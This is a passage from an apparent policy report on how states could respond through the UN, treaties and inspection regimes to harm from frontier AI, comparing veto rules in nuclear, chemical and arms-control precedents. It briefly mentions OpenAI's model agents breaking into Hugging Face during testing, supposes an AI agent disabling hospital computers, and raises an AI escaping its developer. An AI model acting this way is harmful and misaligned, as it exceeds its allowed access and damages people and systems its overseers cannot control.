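The Assembly's vote gave Britain a dignified way out, but American financial pressure probably mattered more. The pound was falling, and Washington refused to support it until Britain withdrew. On 4 November the Assembly also called on the Soviet Union to withdraw its forces from Hungary, after a Soviet veto in the Council. No country could put comparable pressure on Moscow, and Soviet troops stayed in Hungary until 1991.

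The Assembly reacted almost as quickly over Ukraine. On 27 February 2022, two days after Russia's veto, the Council voted 11 to 1, with three abstentions, to call an emergency session of the Assembly. On 2 March the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions. It later suspended Russia's rights in the Human Rights Council and recommended a register of war damage, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023. United Nations University's *11th Emergency Special Session* (2024) lists ten resolutions from the session, which remains open.

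Russia did not withdraw. Support for Ukraine in the Assembly has also shrunk, although the wording of the resolutions changed from year to year. In February 2026, a resolution calling for an immediate ceasefire passed by 107 votes to 12, with 51 abstentions, according to European Western Balkans' *UN General Assembly* (2026).

An older precedent is closer to the pressure that might affect an AI industry. In May 1951 the Assembly recommended that all states embargo arms, oil and other strategic goods to mainland China and North Korea. Beijing did not yet hold China's UN seat. The Assembly could similarly recommend that states stop selling memory chips or lithography machines to a country whose developers were causing harm. The Netherlands and South Korea would decide for themselves whether to comply. They would almost certainly refuse to embargo the United States, because both depend heavily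 on it for their defence.

The Assembly might also do nothing. Gaston points out that it took no action in its 2025–26 session on the American military intervention in Venezuela, in which US forces seized the country's sitting president.

### A debate after every veto

The General Assembly adopted resolution 76/262 without a vote on 26 April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Under the resolution, the Assembly's president must convene a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the same situation. The resolution invites the vetoing state to speak first but cannot require it to explain its veto. So far, every vetoing state has chosen to speak. The United States, France and Britain co-sponsored the resolution, but China and Russia did not.

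By September 2026, permanent members had cast vetoes on 20 dates since the rule began. Gaston's table lists separate Assembly debates for 14 of them and emergency sessions for the other six. Debates on Iran and Western Sahara followed in the autumn. At the Iran debate, China said it had voted to "uphold a correct sense of right and wrong". The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, conceded that the debates "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

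The debates do not seem to have discouraged vetoes. Permanent members blocked seven drafts in 2024, two years after the rule began. Neither debate in the 2025–26 session led to a resolution, even after the Assembly's president had asked members to submit drafts on the Strait of Hormuz. The Western Sahara debate could not save the UN peacekeeping mission there, which Russia's October veto had ended after 35 years. In *Beyond the Veto*, Gaston (2026) argues that the Assembly could preserve some of the mission's work on its own authority. The Assembly did something similar in December 2016. After repeated vetoes on Syria, it created a body to collect and preserve evidence of serious crimes there for later trials.

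For AI, the main weakness of the General Assembly's veto debates is that only an actual veto triggers one. There is no debate if the threat of a veto keeps a draft from reaching a vote, or if a draft gets fewer than nine votes. A harmed state would therefore have a reason to force a vote it expected to lose, if it could first find nine supporters.

### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice can decide a case between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, either in general or through a particular treaty. Of the five permanent members, only Britain now accepts it in general. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in October 1985, during the *Nicaragua* case.

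Treaties offer a narrower route to the International Court of Justice. In 2022 Ukraine sued Russia under the Genocide Convention, through which Russia had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. On 16 March the Court issued a binding order for Russia to suspend its military operations, which Russia ignored. A final judgment against a permanent member can also go unenforced, as Nicaragua's 1986 judgment against the United States did.

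Neither the United States nor China belongs to an AI treaty that would give the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over harm caused by their developers. Governments could grant that jurisdiction in a future agreement, which would let a harmed state obtain a binding judgment. Enforcement would still go through the Security Council unless the agreement provided another method.

The General Assembly can vote to request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice without the accused state's consent. The opinion is authoritative but not binding. In March 2023 the Assembly asked about states' duties on climate change, and the Court answered in July 2025 that states must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate. The Court took ten months, from December 2024 to October 2025, to answer a question on Israel's obligations towards UN relief work. The Assembly has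 since welcomed both opinions. Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change's *Final text of UN climate resolution released ahead of 20 May vote* (2026) describes the climate resolution as an attempt to turn the climate opinion into coordinated action.

In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the Court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. This principle might apply to AI. The Assembly could request an advisory opinion on whether it obliges a government to supervise frontier developers, and on what counts as knowledge when a company does not understand its own system. The answer would help courts and negotiators, but Washington could disregard it, as it does other opinions it disagrees with.

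### Pledges to restrain the veto

Two voluntary pledges to limit use of the veto date from 2015. France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members agree not to use it in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states support the idea. A group of small and medium-sized states drew up a code of conduct for current and future Council members. Its signatories promise not to vote against a "credible" draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. By March 2026, 130 states had signed it. Among the permanent members, only France supports the first pledge, and only France and Britain support the second.

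France and the United Kingdom had stopped casting vetoes long before 2015, so no permanent member has yet given up a veto because of a pledge to refrain from using it in cases of mass atrocity. An AI system that escaped its developer would fall outside both 2015 pledges unless someone used it to commit atrocities.

Governments could draft a similar pledge for AI. Judging by the precedents, France and Britain might sign it, and the United States, China and Russia would not. An international commission that proposed veto restraint in 2001 exempted cases involving a permanent member's "vital state interests". The United States and China would both put frontier AI in that category.

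### One complaint taken through every route

Suppose an AI agent built by an American company disables hospital computers in a country with no seat on the Security Council. The company says it has fixed the fault. The US government refuses to release the agent's logs, suspend the agent or pay compensation, so the harmed country's government takes its complaint to the UN.

| Step | What it needs | What the harmed state could get | What would stay non-binding or unenforced |
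|---|---|---|---|
| Council meeting | Nine votes, if the United States objects | A public hearing and its evidence on the record | Everything said there. The United States need not answer |
| Draft under Chapter VI | Nine votes and American abstention | An inquiry and recommended terms of settlement | The recommended terms. In practice, nobody would enforce the duty to abstain |
| Draft under Chapter VII | Nine votes and no veto | A recorded American veto | No order would exist |
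| Assembly debate under resolution 76/262 | A veto in the Council | An American explanation before all UN members | The debate and the president's summary |
| Uniting for Peace, or an ordinary Assembly resolution | Two-thirds of the Assembly | A call to suspend the system, a register of damage and a body to preserve evidence | The call to suspend. The new body could not enter the United States without permission |
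| Case at the Court | American consent | A binding judgment | Compliance, since the United States could veto enforcement |
| Advisory opinion | A vote in the Assembly | A statement of what governments owe to states harmed by their AI companies | The opinion |
| Veto-restraint pledge | American signature, and an atrocity | Nothing | The pledge itself |

The harmed state could take these steps in a different order or skip the Council altogether. One advantage of going to the Council first is that a veto would identify the United States as the obstacle. But a state outside the Council that proposes a draft resolution needs a member to request a vote on it, and members that depend on American technology or protection might decline. If the developer were Chinese, the harmed state would face the same obstacles, but different governments would be reluctant to offend Beijing.

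The register of damage might be the most useful result, because it would preserve claims until a later American government, or a court with jurisdiction over the company, was willing to consider them. The logs would remain unavailable unless the company released them or an American court or agency required it to. The harmed state could also act under its own law, by banning the company's products or prosecuting its local staff, and the Assembly's support might encourage other states to do the same.

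The routes also differ greatly in speed. The Hugging Face break-in lasted five days. Two of the Assembly's fastest responses were its call for a ceasefire over Suez, which took four days, and its condemnation of the invasion of Ukraine, which took six. An advisory opinion would probably arrive after the company had replaced the model that caused the harm.

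## Treaties designed so that a violator cannot block the response

The Charter gives a harmed state several ways to embarrass a permanent member but no way to compel one. But states can write a treaty with its own rules on who inspects, who decides whether a member has cheated, and what happens next, and those rules can deny the accused member a vote. The United States proposed such a treaty in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

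### The Baruch Plan

The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a UN Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. Its members were the eleven states then on the Security Council, plus Canada.

The American proposal grew out of a report that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other experts wrote for the State Department that spring. They thought inspection alone could not work, so they wanted a UN authority to own all uranium production and run every plant that could make bomb material. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the authority would have spread its plants across many countries, so that no state would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

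President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch revised it to leave more of the industry in private hands and to make punishment central. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the Commission on 14 June 1946, in the speech reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The treaty would fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants or interfering with its work. Baruch thought a state might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working.

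The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council would supervise, with its permanent members keeping their veto. The United States would have had to give up its bombs with little assurance that the Soviet Union was not building any.

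The two sides moved closer during the autumn. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's personal archive. Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote, but he would not give up the veto over punishment.

On 30 December the Commission adopted its report, including Baruch's clause, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, New York Herald Tribune). Britain, France and China voted with the United States, so four of the five permanent members endorsed giving up the veto on this one subject. The plan still needed the Security Council's approval, and in June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution that would have given it.

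### Why the plan failed

The veto dispute probably did not decide the outcome. Several Americans thought at the time that the issue Baruch was fighting over would never matter. The columnist Walter Lippmann and Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, argued that if the system broke down, so would cooperation in the UN. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, said the other signatories could then take any action they thought necessary, including war. Time's *Atomic Age* observed that a nation immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably also refuse its punishment.

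The order of the steps was a more practical obstacle. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of uranium supplies, including the Soviet Union's. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have learned a great deal and then withdrawn.

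It is also doubtful that either government wanted the plan to succeed. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and Gromyko wrote decades later that Stalin would never have given it up. OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, records that Washington refused to surrender its deterrent without adequate controls while Soviet troops seemed to threaten Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe add that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed secrets that Moscow thought it needed to survive.

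By December 1946 the veto was the only major disagreement left in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's report. But giving up the veto would not have stopped the Soviet programme, which tested a bomb in August 1949. An AI treaty that only took away the violator's vote could fail in the same way. One obstacle might be smaller for AI, because only the United States had bombs to give up in 1946, whereas the United States and China both have frontier developers and could accept the same limit on the same day.

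### Referral by the atomic agency

The governments that founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 settled for much less than Baruch had wanted. The agency does not own the world's uranium, and without the Security Council it can impose only limited penalties.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors verify what states declare. If they find a breach, the director general reports it to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors, which votes on whether the state has violated its obligations. No member of the Board has a veto. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, although Russia and China voted against. The Board can cut off the agency's technical help and ask for the return of material it has supplied, and the agency's members can suspend a violator's membership rights. For anything harsher, the agency depends on referral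 to the Security Council, which need not act.

A referral can fail, as it did with Syria. In June 2011 the Board reported Syria to the Council for secretly building a reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007. Russia and China had voted against the referral, and the Council took no action.

Under this arrangement, a permanent member can be found in violation and still block the penalty. If governments copied it for AI, a board could find that an American or Chinese developer had broken a training limit, but either government could veto any sanctions the board asked for.

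### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, includes all five permanent members and gives none of them special status. Members must declare and destroy their chemical weapons. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), regularly visits declared military and industrial sites and investigates alleged attacks, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025).

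Any member can also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, declared or not. The procedure makes inspection the default:

1. The accuser names the site and the suspected breach.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 elected members, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. This takes three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part.
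3. If the Executive Council does not stop it, inspectors travel to the site. The accused state may not refuse them, but it can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate what they see.
4. The state must let them inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

Under this rule, the United States would have to find 31 governments willing to protect it, whereas the usual kind of voting rule would require it only to keep its accusers from winning a majority.

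No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after the chemical attack at Douma in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes. In October 2021, 45 members formally questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. They were not satisfied with its answers but did not request an inspection. Governments may fear that inspectors will find nothing, or that the accused state will demand an inspection in return.

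Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures and, in grave cases, take the matter to the General Assembly and the Security Council. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia opposed the decision but could not veto it. In November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the convention's Executive Council. These are mild penalties for a great power, and harsher ones depend on the Security Council or on individual governments.

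The treaty did help to remove the world's two largest declared stockpiles. Russia finished destroying about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents in September 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of nearly 28,000 tonnes in July 2023. OPCW inspectors verified the destruction. Both countries missed the final deadline of 2012, and neither gave up much of military value. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the treaty opened for signature. The nerve agent used in Salisbury six months after Russia finished suggests that Russia had not declared everything.

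The United States, too, can limit inspections. Its law lets the president refuse one on security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. A similar law for AI might let inspectors into a data centre but stop them from sending a model or its logs to foreign experts.

### Arms control between two rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, checked each other's compliance with arms treaties without a neutral judge. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Each monitored the other with satellites. For 13 years, American inspectors were also stationed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors were stationed outside one in Utah. New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed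 each up to 18 inspections a year.

Under such treaties, each side decides for itself whether the other is cheating, and neither can block the other's conclusion. The penalty for cheating is that the injured party stops complying or leaves. The usual withdrawal clause lets a state leave after a few months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

A party can always respond to a violation by suspending its own compliance or withdrawing, but doing so may destroy the treaty. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaching the INF Treaty, and in 2019 it withdrew. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, and the United States soon stopped sharing its own data. The treaty's terms allowed no extension beyond February 2026. China has never accepted limits of this kind on its nuclear forces in an agreement with the United States, so the two countries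 would have no experience with bilateral verification to build on.

### Two designs for AI

The most detailed AI treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to be catastrophic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives a shorter account and a staged path to adoption.

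Under the proposal, members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations (floating-point operations) and monitor those that use more than 10²². Frontier models already exceed the upper limit. Members would move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored sites and restrict research that could make small clusters dangerous. A technical body would track chips and inspect sites, and American and Chinese intelligence agencies would make their own checks.

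A run between the two limits would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Each government could therefore veto the other's dangerous run, whereas a Security Council veto blocks the response to a dangerous activity.

Accusations of cheating would be harder to settle. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would decide everything by consensus, including whether to order a challenge inspection and whether a member had broken the agreement. Either government could therefore block a challenge inspection of its own territory with one vote, instead of the 31 needed under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, but the Executive Council could take no further action without that government's agreement.

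The draft deals with this deadlock by allowing members to act alone. If there were credible evidence that any state was trying to develop superintelligence, a member could impose sanctions, appeal to the Security Council and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the facilities. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, but condemning it would also require consensus, so an attacker with a seat on the Council could block the finding.

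Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat of force openly strengthens deterrence, and that no agreement could prevent a state from defending itself anyway. The legal basis is weak. Article 51 of the Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and few lawyers would count a training run as one. Under Article 103, Charter duties prevail over those in other treaties. The threat might be believable against a small state, but carrying it out against the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power. Baruch's critics made roughly the same point when they said that the last sanction was war.

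Drafters could combine this proposal with the chemical rule, so that a challenge inspection went ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council voted against it. The council would need more members, because two governments cannot form a three-quarters majority without the accused. The United States and China would probably resist letting other states share that decision, which may be why Scher and colleagues gave them equal control.

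A treaty outside the UN could also deal with Taiwan more easily than the Security Council. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for its chip factories.

The main alternative is an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, an idea experts and officials have proposed since at least 2021. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical regimes as the best precedents for enforceable rules on AI. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) calls for a General Assembly process on verification and a widely representative body that could restrict the most dangerous systems. He argues that a club of democracies, which Amodei had proposed, could not monitor the places where many of the risks arise.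 Ryan leaves open who could block a restriction and what would happen to a government that ignored one.

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds no political appetite among governments for anything as elaborate as the IAEA, and notes that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention an agency.

| Design | Who verifies | Who decides on a violation | Who can block | Penalty |
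|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | An international authority that also runs the dangerous plants | The authority reports, and the Security Council acts without a veto | No single state | Fixed in the treaty, possibly including war |
| IAEA | Agency inspectors | The Board, by vote | Any permanent member, once the case reaches the Security Council | Loss of agency help or membership rights, then whatever the Security Council orders |
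| Chemical Weapons Convention | OPCW inspectors | The members, by vote | 31 of 41 Executive Council members can stop a challenge inspection | Suspended rights and recommended sanctions, then referral |
| INF Treaty and New START | Each side, with satellites and inspectors | Each side for itself | Nobody, though either side can obstruct inspections | The other side stops complying or withdraws |
| MIRI draft | A technical body, and American and Chinese agencies | The Executive Council, by consensus | The United States or China | Sanctions and loss of chips, or an attack by a member acting alone |
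| AI agency on the IAEA model | Agency inspectors | A board, by vote | Any permanent member, after referral | Loss of shared benefits, then whatever the Security Council orders |

### Snapback against the United States or China

Suppose the Security Council endorsed a training limit and listed sanctions for breaking it, suspended for as long as both countries complied. If China then complained that an American company had exceeded the limit, the sanctions would take effect after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. The United States would need nine votes and no veto to stop the sanctions, and China could veto, so on paper the clause works against a permanent member.

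The United States would be reluctant to sign a treaty with a snapback clause because China could bring sanctions into force by its complaint alone. The United States could do the same to China. Russia and China accepted snapback in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal because Iran was the only target. Negotiators could reduce false accusations by requiring a finding from independent inspectors before the countdown to sanctions began, but the two governments would then disagree over who appointed the inspectors.

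Unlike in Iran's case, there would also be no old sanctions to restore. The Council has never imposed sanctions on the United States, and it has none on the People's Republic of China, so each would have to vote in advance for penalties against itself.

Even if a violator could not block the penalties, other states would still have to apply them. Russia and China largely undid the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran by refusing to recognise it, and a violator with the world's largest economy would find it easier to persuade others to do the same.

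The World Trade Organization offers better evidence that a reversed voting rule can influence a great power. Since 1995 its members have had to adopt each ruling on a trade dispute unless every member present, including the winner, agrees to reject it. In November 2003 the United States lost a case over its steel tariffs. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on $2.2 billion of American goods, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December.

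The United States later blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, which still required consensus, and the body could no longer hear cases after December 2019. Members of the Iran sanctions committee that had lost the argument over snapback similarly held up the appointment of its experts and chair. An AI clause would therefore need automatic rules for filling posts and paying for inspections as well as for imposing penalties.

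A snapback clause is more likely to work if the complaining state can carry out the automatic penalty by itself. The European Union, for example, could raise its own tariffs in 2003. Under an AI treaty, a confirmed breach might release the other side from the training limit or end its duty to share test results. Releasing it from the limit would be a credible penalty, but it would also restart the race that the treaty was meant to stop.

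Scher and colleagues mention a technical equivalent, in which chipmakers would make new chips with locks that need continuing approval from several governments, so a country that left the treaty would gradually lose the use of its hardware. Alternatively, each country could install switches in its own clusters that let the other shut them down permanently. Neither would need a Security Council vote. But a government would have to trust that its rival could not use the switch in a crisis, and developers would have to secure the locks against a state determined to remove them.

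### Compliance without a central enforcer

Provisions that stop a violator from blocking the response may be unnecessary. Great powers often keep agreements because each wants the other to keep them, and the United States and the Soviet Union needed no court to enforce the INF Treaty. On this view, the veto matters little to an AI treaty between Washington and Beijing, because each side would comply to avoid losing the other's compliance.

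Koonin argues that nations comply with treaties when they give up little by doing so and defect when they would give up more. He expects open societies to obey an AI treaty visibly, while authoritarian governments could cheat in secret. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention has no inspectors, and although it lets states complain to the Security Council, Moscow could have vetoed any investigation.

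That history supports reciprocity only where each side can check the other's compliance, and governments do not always want such checks. Ryan recalls that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, ending years of negotiation.

Checks also have to catch a violator before it gains too much. A few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads, but even a short breach of an AI treaty might matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

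Under the MIRI draft, an accused state has 24 hours to admit challenge inspectors after the Executive Council approves a visit, and a large data centre could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in that time. The draft counts one H100 as 990 trillion operations a second. At that rate, a site with 81,000 H100-equivalents, the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre, could finish in about three and a half hours at full speed, or seven at half speed. Sixteen H100s running without a break would need about two years, so unmonitored clusters below that size pose little danger for now. Large sites would need permanent monitors, more like the American inspectors at Votkinsk.

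Small clusters would become more dangerous as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. To give the same protection, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. More recent estimates suggest even faster progress. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research, which is harder to monitor than a data centre. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. They would also offer asylum to whistleblowers.

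The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* concludes that outsiders can verify the amount and location of computing power now or in the near future, but cannot yet reliably verify a model's inner workings. It suggests tamper-detecting power meters, monitors on the connections between chips, and neutral data centres that rivals would build and guard together. Experts consulted about building verification into the chips themselves gave views ranging from production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars to its being impossible.

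The Board also describes the trade-off between monitoring and secrecy that hampered the Baruch Plan. A government may regard even the location of its chips as a military secret, and monitoring thorough enough to satisfy Beijing might also help Beijing steal an American model. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets two parties run a test without seeing each other's data, could ease the problem, but the Board doubts that it is secure against every attack by a state.

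A more modest start would be to have developers report large training runs in advance and cloud companies check those reports before supplying the chips. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 could carry these notices between the two governments. Developers could still avoid the check by renting chips in a third country.

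## Credibility: rules made by those they would least bind

A Security Council resolution could close that loophole because it would also bind the third country. But the United States and China would be its main drafters and the least likely to be punished under it. Governments have complained about this kind of lawmaking since 2001, when the Council began issuing general rules for all states.

### The Council as lawmaker

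Before 2001 the Council's binding resolutions mostly dealt with one country or one war. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it unanimously adopted resolution 1373, which had no target state and no end date. The resolution obliged every government to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge, but it did not define terrorism. Costa Rica's delegate remarked that, for the first time in history, the Council had made law for the rest of the international community (Talmon, *The Security Council as World Legislature*, 2005).

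The next attempt openly favoured one permanent member. The United States had not joined the new International Criminal Court and wanted its peacekeepers kept out of the Court's reach. In June 2002 it vetoed an extension of the UN mission in Bosnia to press this demand. Two weeks later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1422, which asked the Court not to investigate or prosecute peacekeeping personnel from states outside the Court for a year. Brazil, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa protested in a joint letter. The Council renewed the exemption once, in 2003. The next year the United States dropped its request for another renewal because it could not count on the nine votes needed.

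Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, groups resolution 1422 with resolution 1373 and resolution 1540, the 2004 resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from private groups. Of the three, only resolution 1422, the exemption from the Court, has lapsed. It had an expiry date, and enough elected members were unwilling to renew it.

The dispute over lawmaking came to a head with resolution 1540. The American government took nearly three months to draft it, three more to persuade the other permanent members and one to win over the ten elected members, according to Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD*. American officials wanted a vote before May, when Pakistan, the most uneasy member, would assume the Council presidency. Six countries not on the Council, including Mexico, South Africa and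 Switzerland, asked for an open debate, which the Council held on 22 April 2004.

The UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), a verbatim record, contains most of the arguments that an AI resolution would meet. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, said that a body in which five states kept nuclear weapons and could veto any action was not the right one to oversee nonproliferation. India's ambassador, V. K. Nambiar, asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" The Philippine delegate said that his country made no such weapons and so had nothing to proliferate, yet would have the same duties as countries that made them.

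According to the UN Security Council's record of the afternoon session, Egypt argued that the Charter gives the Council no legislative authority. Mexico worried about the precedent for "other new issues on the world agenda", which now include AI.

Britain's delegate, Adam Thomson, replied that "only the Security Council can act with the necessary speed and authority" against such an urgent threat. He also promised that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. This protected small states against any ally of the sponsors that might claim a right to attack them. It protected the permanent members far more, because any of them could veto a new decision against itself.

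The sponsors revised the draft three times before the vote on 28 April.

| Objection | Some of those who raised it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The draft ignored disarmament by states that already had the weapons | Germany, New Zealand, South Africa | A mention in the preamble, which imposes no duty |
| It might push states into treaties they had not joined | India, Pakistan | Wording limited to each treaty's existing members |
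| It might reach back to past smuggling | Pakistan | The word "henceforth" |
| Chapter VII might serve as a pretext for force | Cuba, Pakistan | Chapter VII stayed, and the sponsors gave spoken assurances |
| The committee needed a clear mandate and an end date | Algeria, Egypt | A limit of two years, which the Council has since extended to 2032 |
| The Council had no right to legislate | Egypt, India, Indonesia, Pakistan | The resolution stayed binding, but each state could choose its own laws |

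The sponsors removed or softened phrases that might have hurt particular governments, but they accepted no new duty to disarm. Spain, a co-sponsor, said the resolution would not make states with such weapons disarm any faster. Britain warned that adding too many subjects would risk deadlock. Britain was probably right, because the permanent members would never have agreed to binding disarmament duties. But the same reasoning would keep limits on American and Chinese developers out of an AI resolution.

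Akram voted for the text, but the record of the vote, the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), shows that he repeated that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". He added that it could not enforce the nuclear obligations of its five veto-holding members.

### How compliance fared

Pakistan and India, two of the loudest critics, both passed laws of the kind resolution 1540 required. Pakistan adopted an export-control act in September 2004, and India adopted an act on weapons of mass destruction in 2005. India did so after its ambassador, Nambiar, told the Council in his *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* that it would not accept externally prescribed standards that infringed its sovereignty. Pakistan had its own reasons to act after the exposure of Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network, so the resolution only partly explains its law.

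Both governments kept foreigners away from their arsenals. Akram told the Council that Pakistan would accept no "demand for access, much less inspections". Pakistan has faced no penalty for that refusal, and a government with a veto would have even less reason to fear one.

Of the UN's 193 members, 185 have sent the 1540 Committee a first report on their laws. The committee wrote to the remaining eight in June 2024, and none had reported by the following summer. These figures measure paperwork, and the committee warns in its *1540 Matrices* that a mark in the experts' grid does not mean the state has fully met the obligation. In the 2016 review, the grid had 332 boxes for each state, or 64,076 in total. A state could fill many of them with laws that its customs officers never enforced.

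The permanent members also control the experts who do the checking. In March 2026 the committee had six of its nine experts and no chair, according to Security Council Report. Russia insists that the experts work under the committee's strict direction. The United States wants less supervision and has complained that one member's objections kept the experts from attending regional meetings. The committee's decisions must be unanimous, so a single government can slow the monitoring of every other country.

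A general duty can also do harm where a government is eager to comply. *Anti-Terrorism Resolutions*, a critique in the Journal of Terrorism Research, argues that resolution 1373 played a substantial part in India's debate over its anti-terrorism laws. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act in 2002 and repealed it two years later after complaints that police and state governments had abused it. A duty to stop dangerous uses of AI could similarly give a government an excuse to restrict what its citizens ask a chatbot.

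Wang concludes that the Council learned from resolution 1540 and has largely stopped adopting measures like it in the past decade. The exceptions concerned terrorism, including resolutions in 2014 and 2017 on people who travel abroad to fight. Russia and the United States found it easier to agree in 2004 than they do now, so an AI resolution would face the old complaints and a harder negotiation.

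### An AI resolution on the model of 1540

If the United States and China nevertheless drafted a resolution, they would probably begin with a finding that the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to terrorists and criminals threatens the peace. They would then order every state to pass laws against it and report to a committee. The clauses in this table are invented, but they follow the structure of resolution 1540.

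| Duty on every state | What it could do | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Punish anyone who steals model weights, or who sells or knowingly runs stolen ones | Leave thieves with fewer buyers and fewer places to run a model | Theft by intelligence services, and weights that a developer has published |
| Punish the use of AI to make biological weapons or disable vital services | Create offences where a country has none, and help police cooperate | Military use, and accidents during a company's lawful tests |
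| Control the export and resale of advanced chips | Strengthen customs checks in transit countries | Purchases that governments approve |
| Make data centres identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power | Give investigators a trail to follow | Training that a company does on its own chips |
| Report to the committee and ask for help | Supply draft laws and training to states with little expertise | Any check on whether a report is true |

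The first duty has the best chance, because developers in both countries have weights worth stealing. The drafters would still have to define theft, and Beijing would refuse a definition that covered distillation.

Chip smuggling would be harder to include. Much of the known smuggling brings American-designed chips into China, so Beijing would be voting to enforce American export controls against its own companies. In 2004, China had the word "interdiction" removed from resolution 1540 because it distrusted an American-led group that intercepted shipments. China might accept a clause about sales to terrorists, or to states under UN sanctions such as North Korea.

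Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor, which the American delegate summed up in 2004 as "those not authorized by the State", would exclude lawful developers. OpenAI was testing its own model for itself when the model's agents broke into Hugging Face. A software agent is not clearly a person or entity under the resolution, and the company was not a terrorist group. The resolution would therefore not cover the kind of incident that brought the heads of AI companies before the Council two months later.

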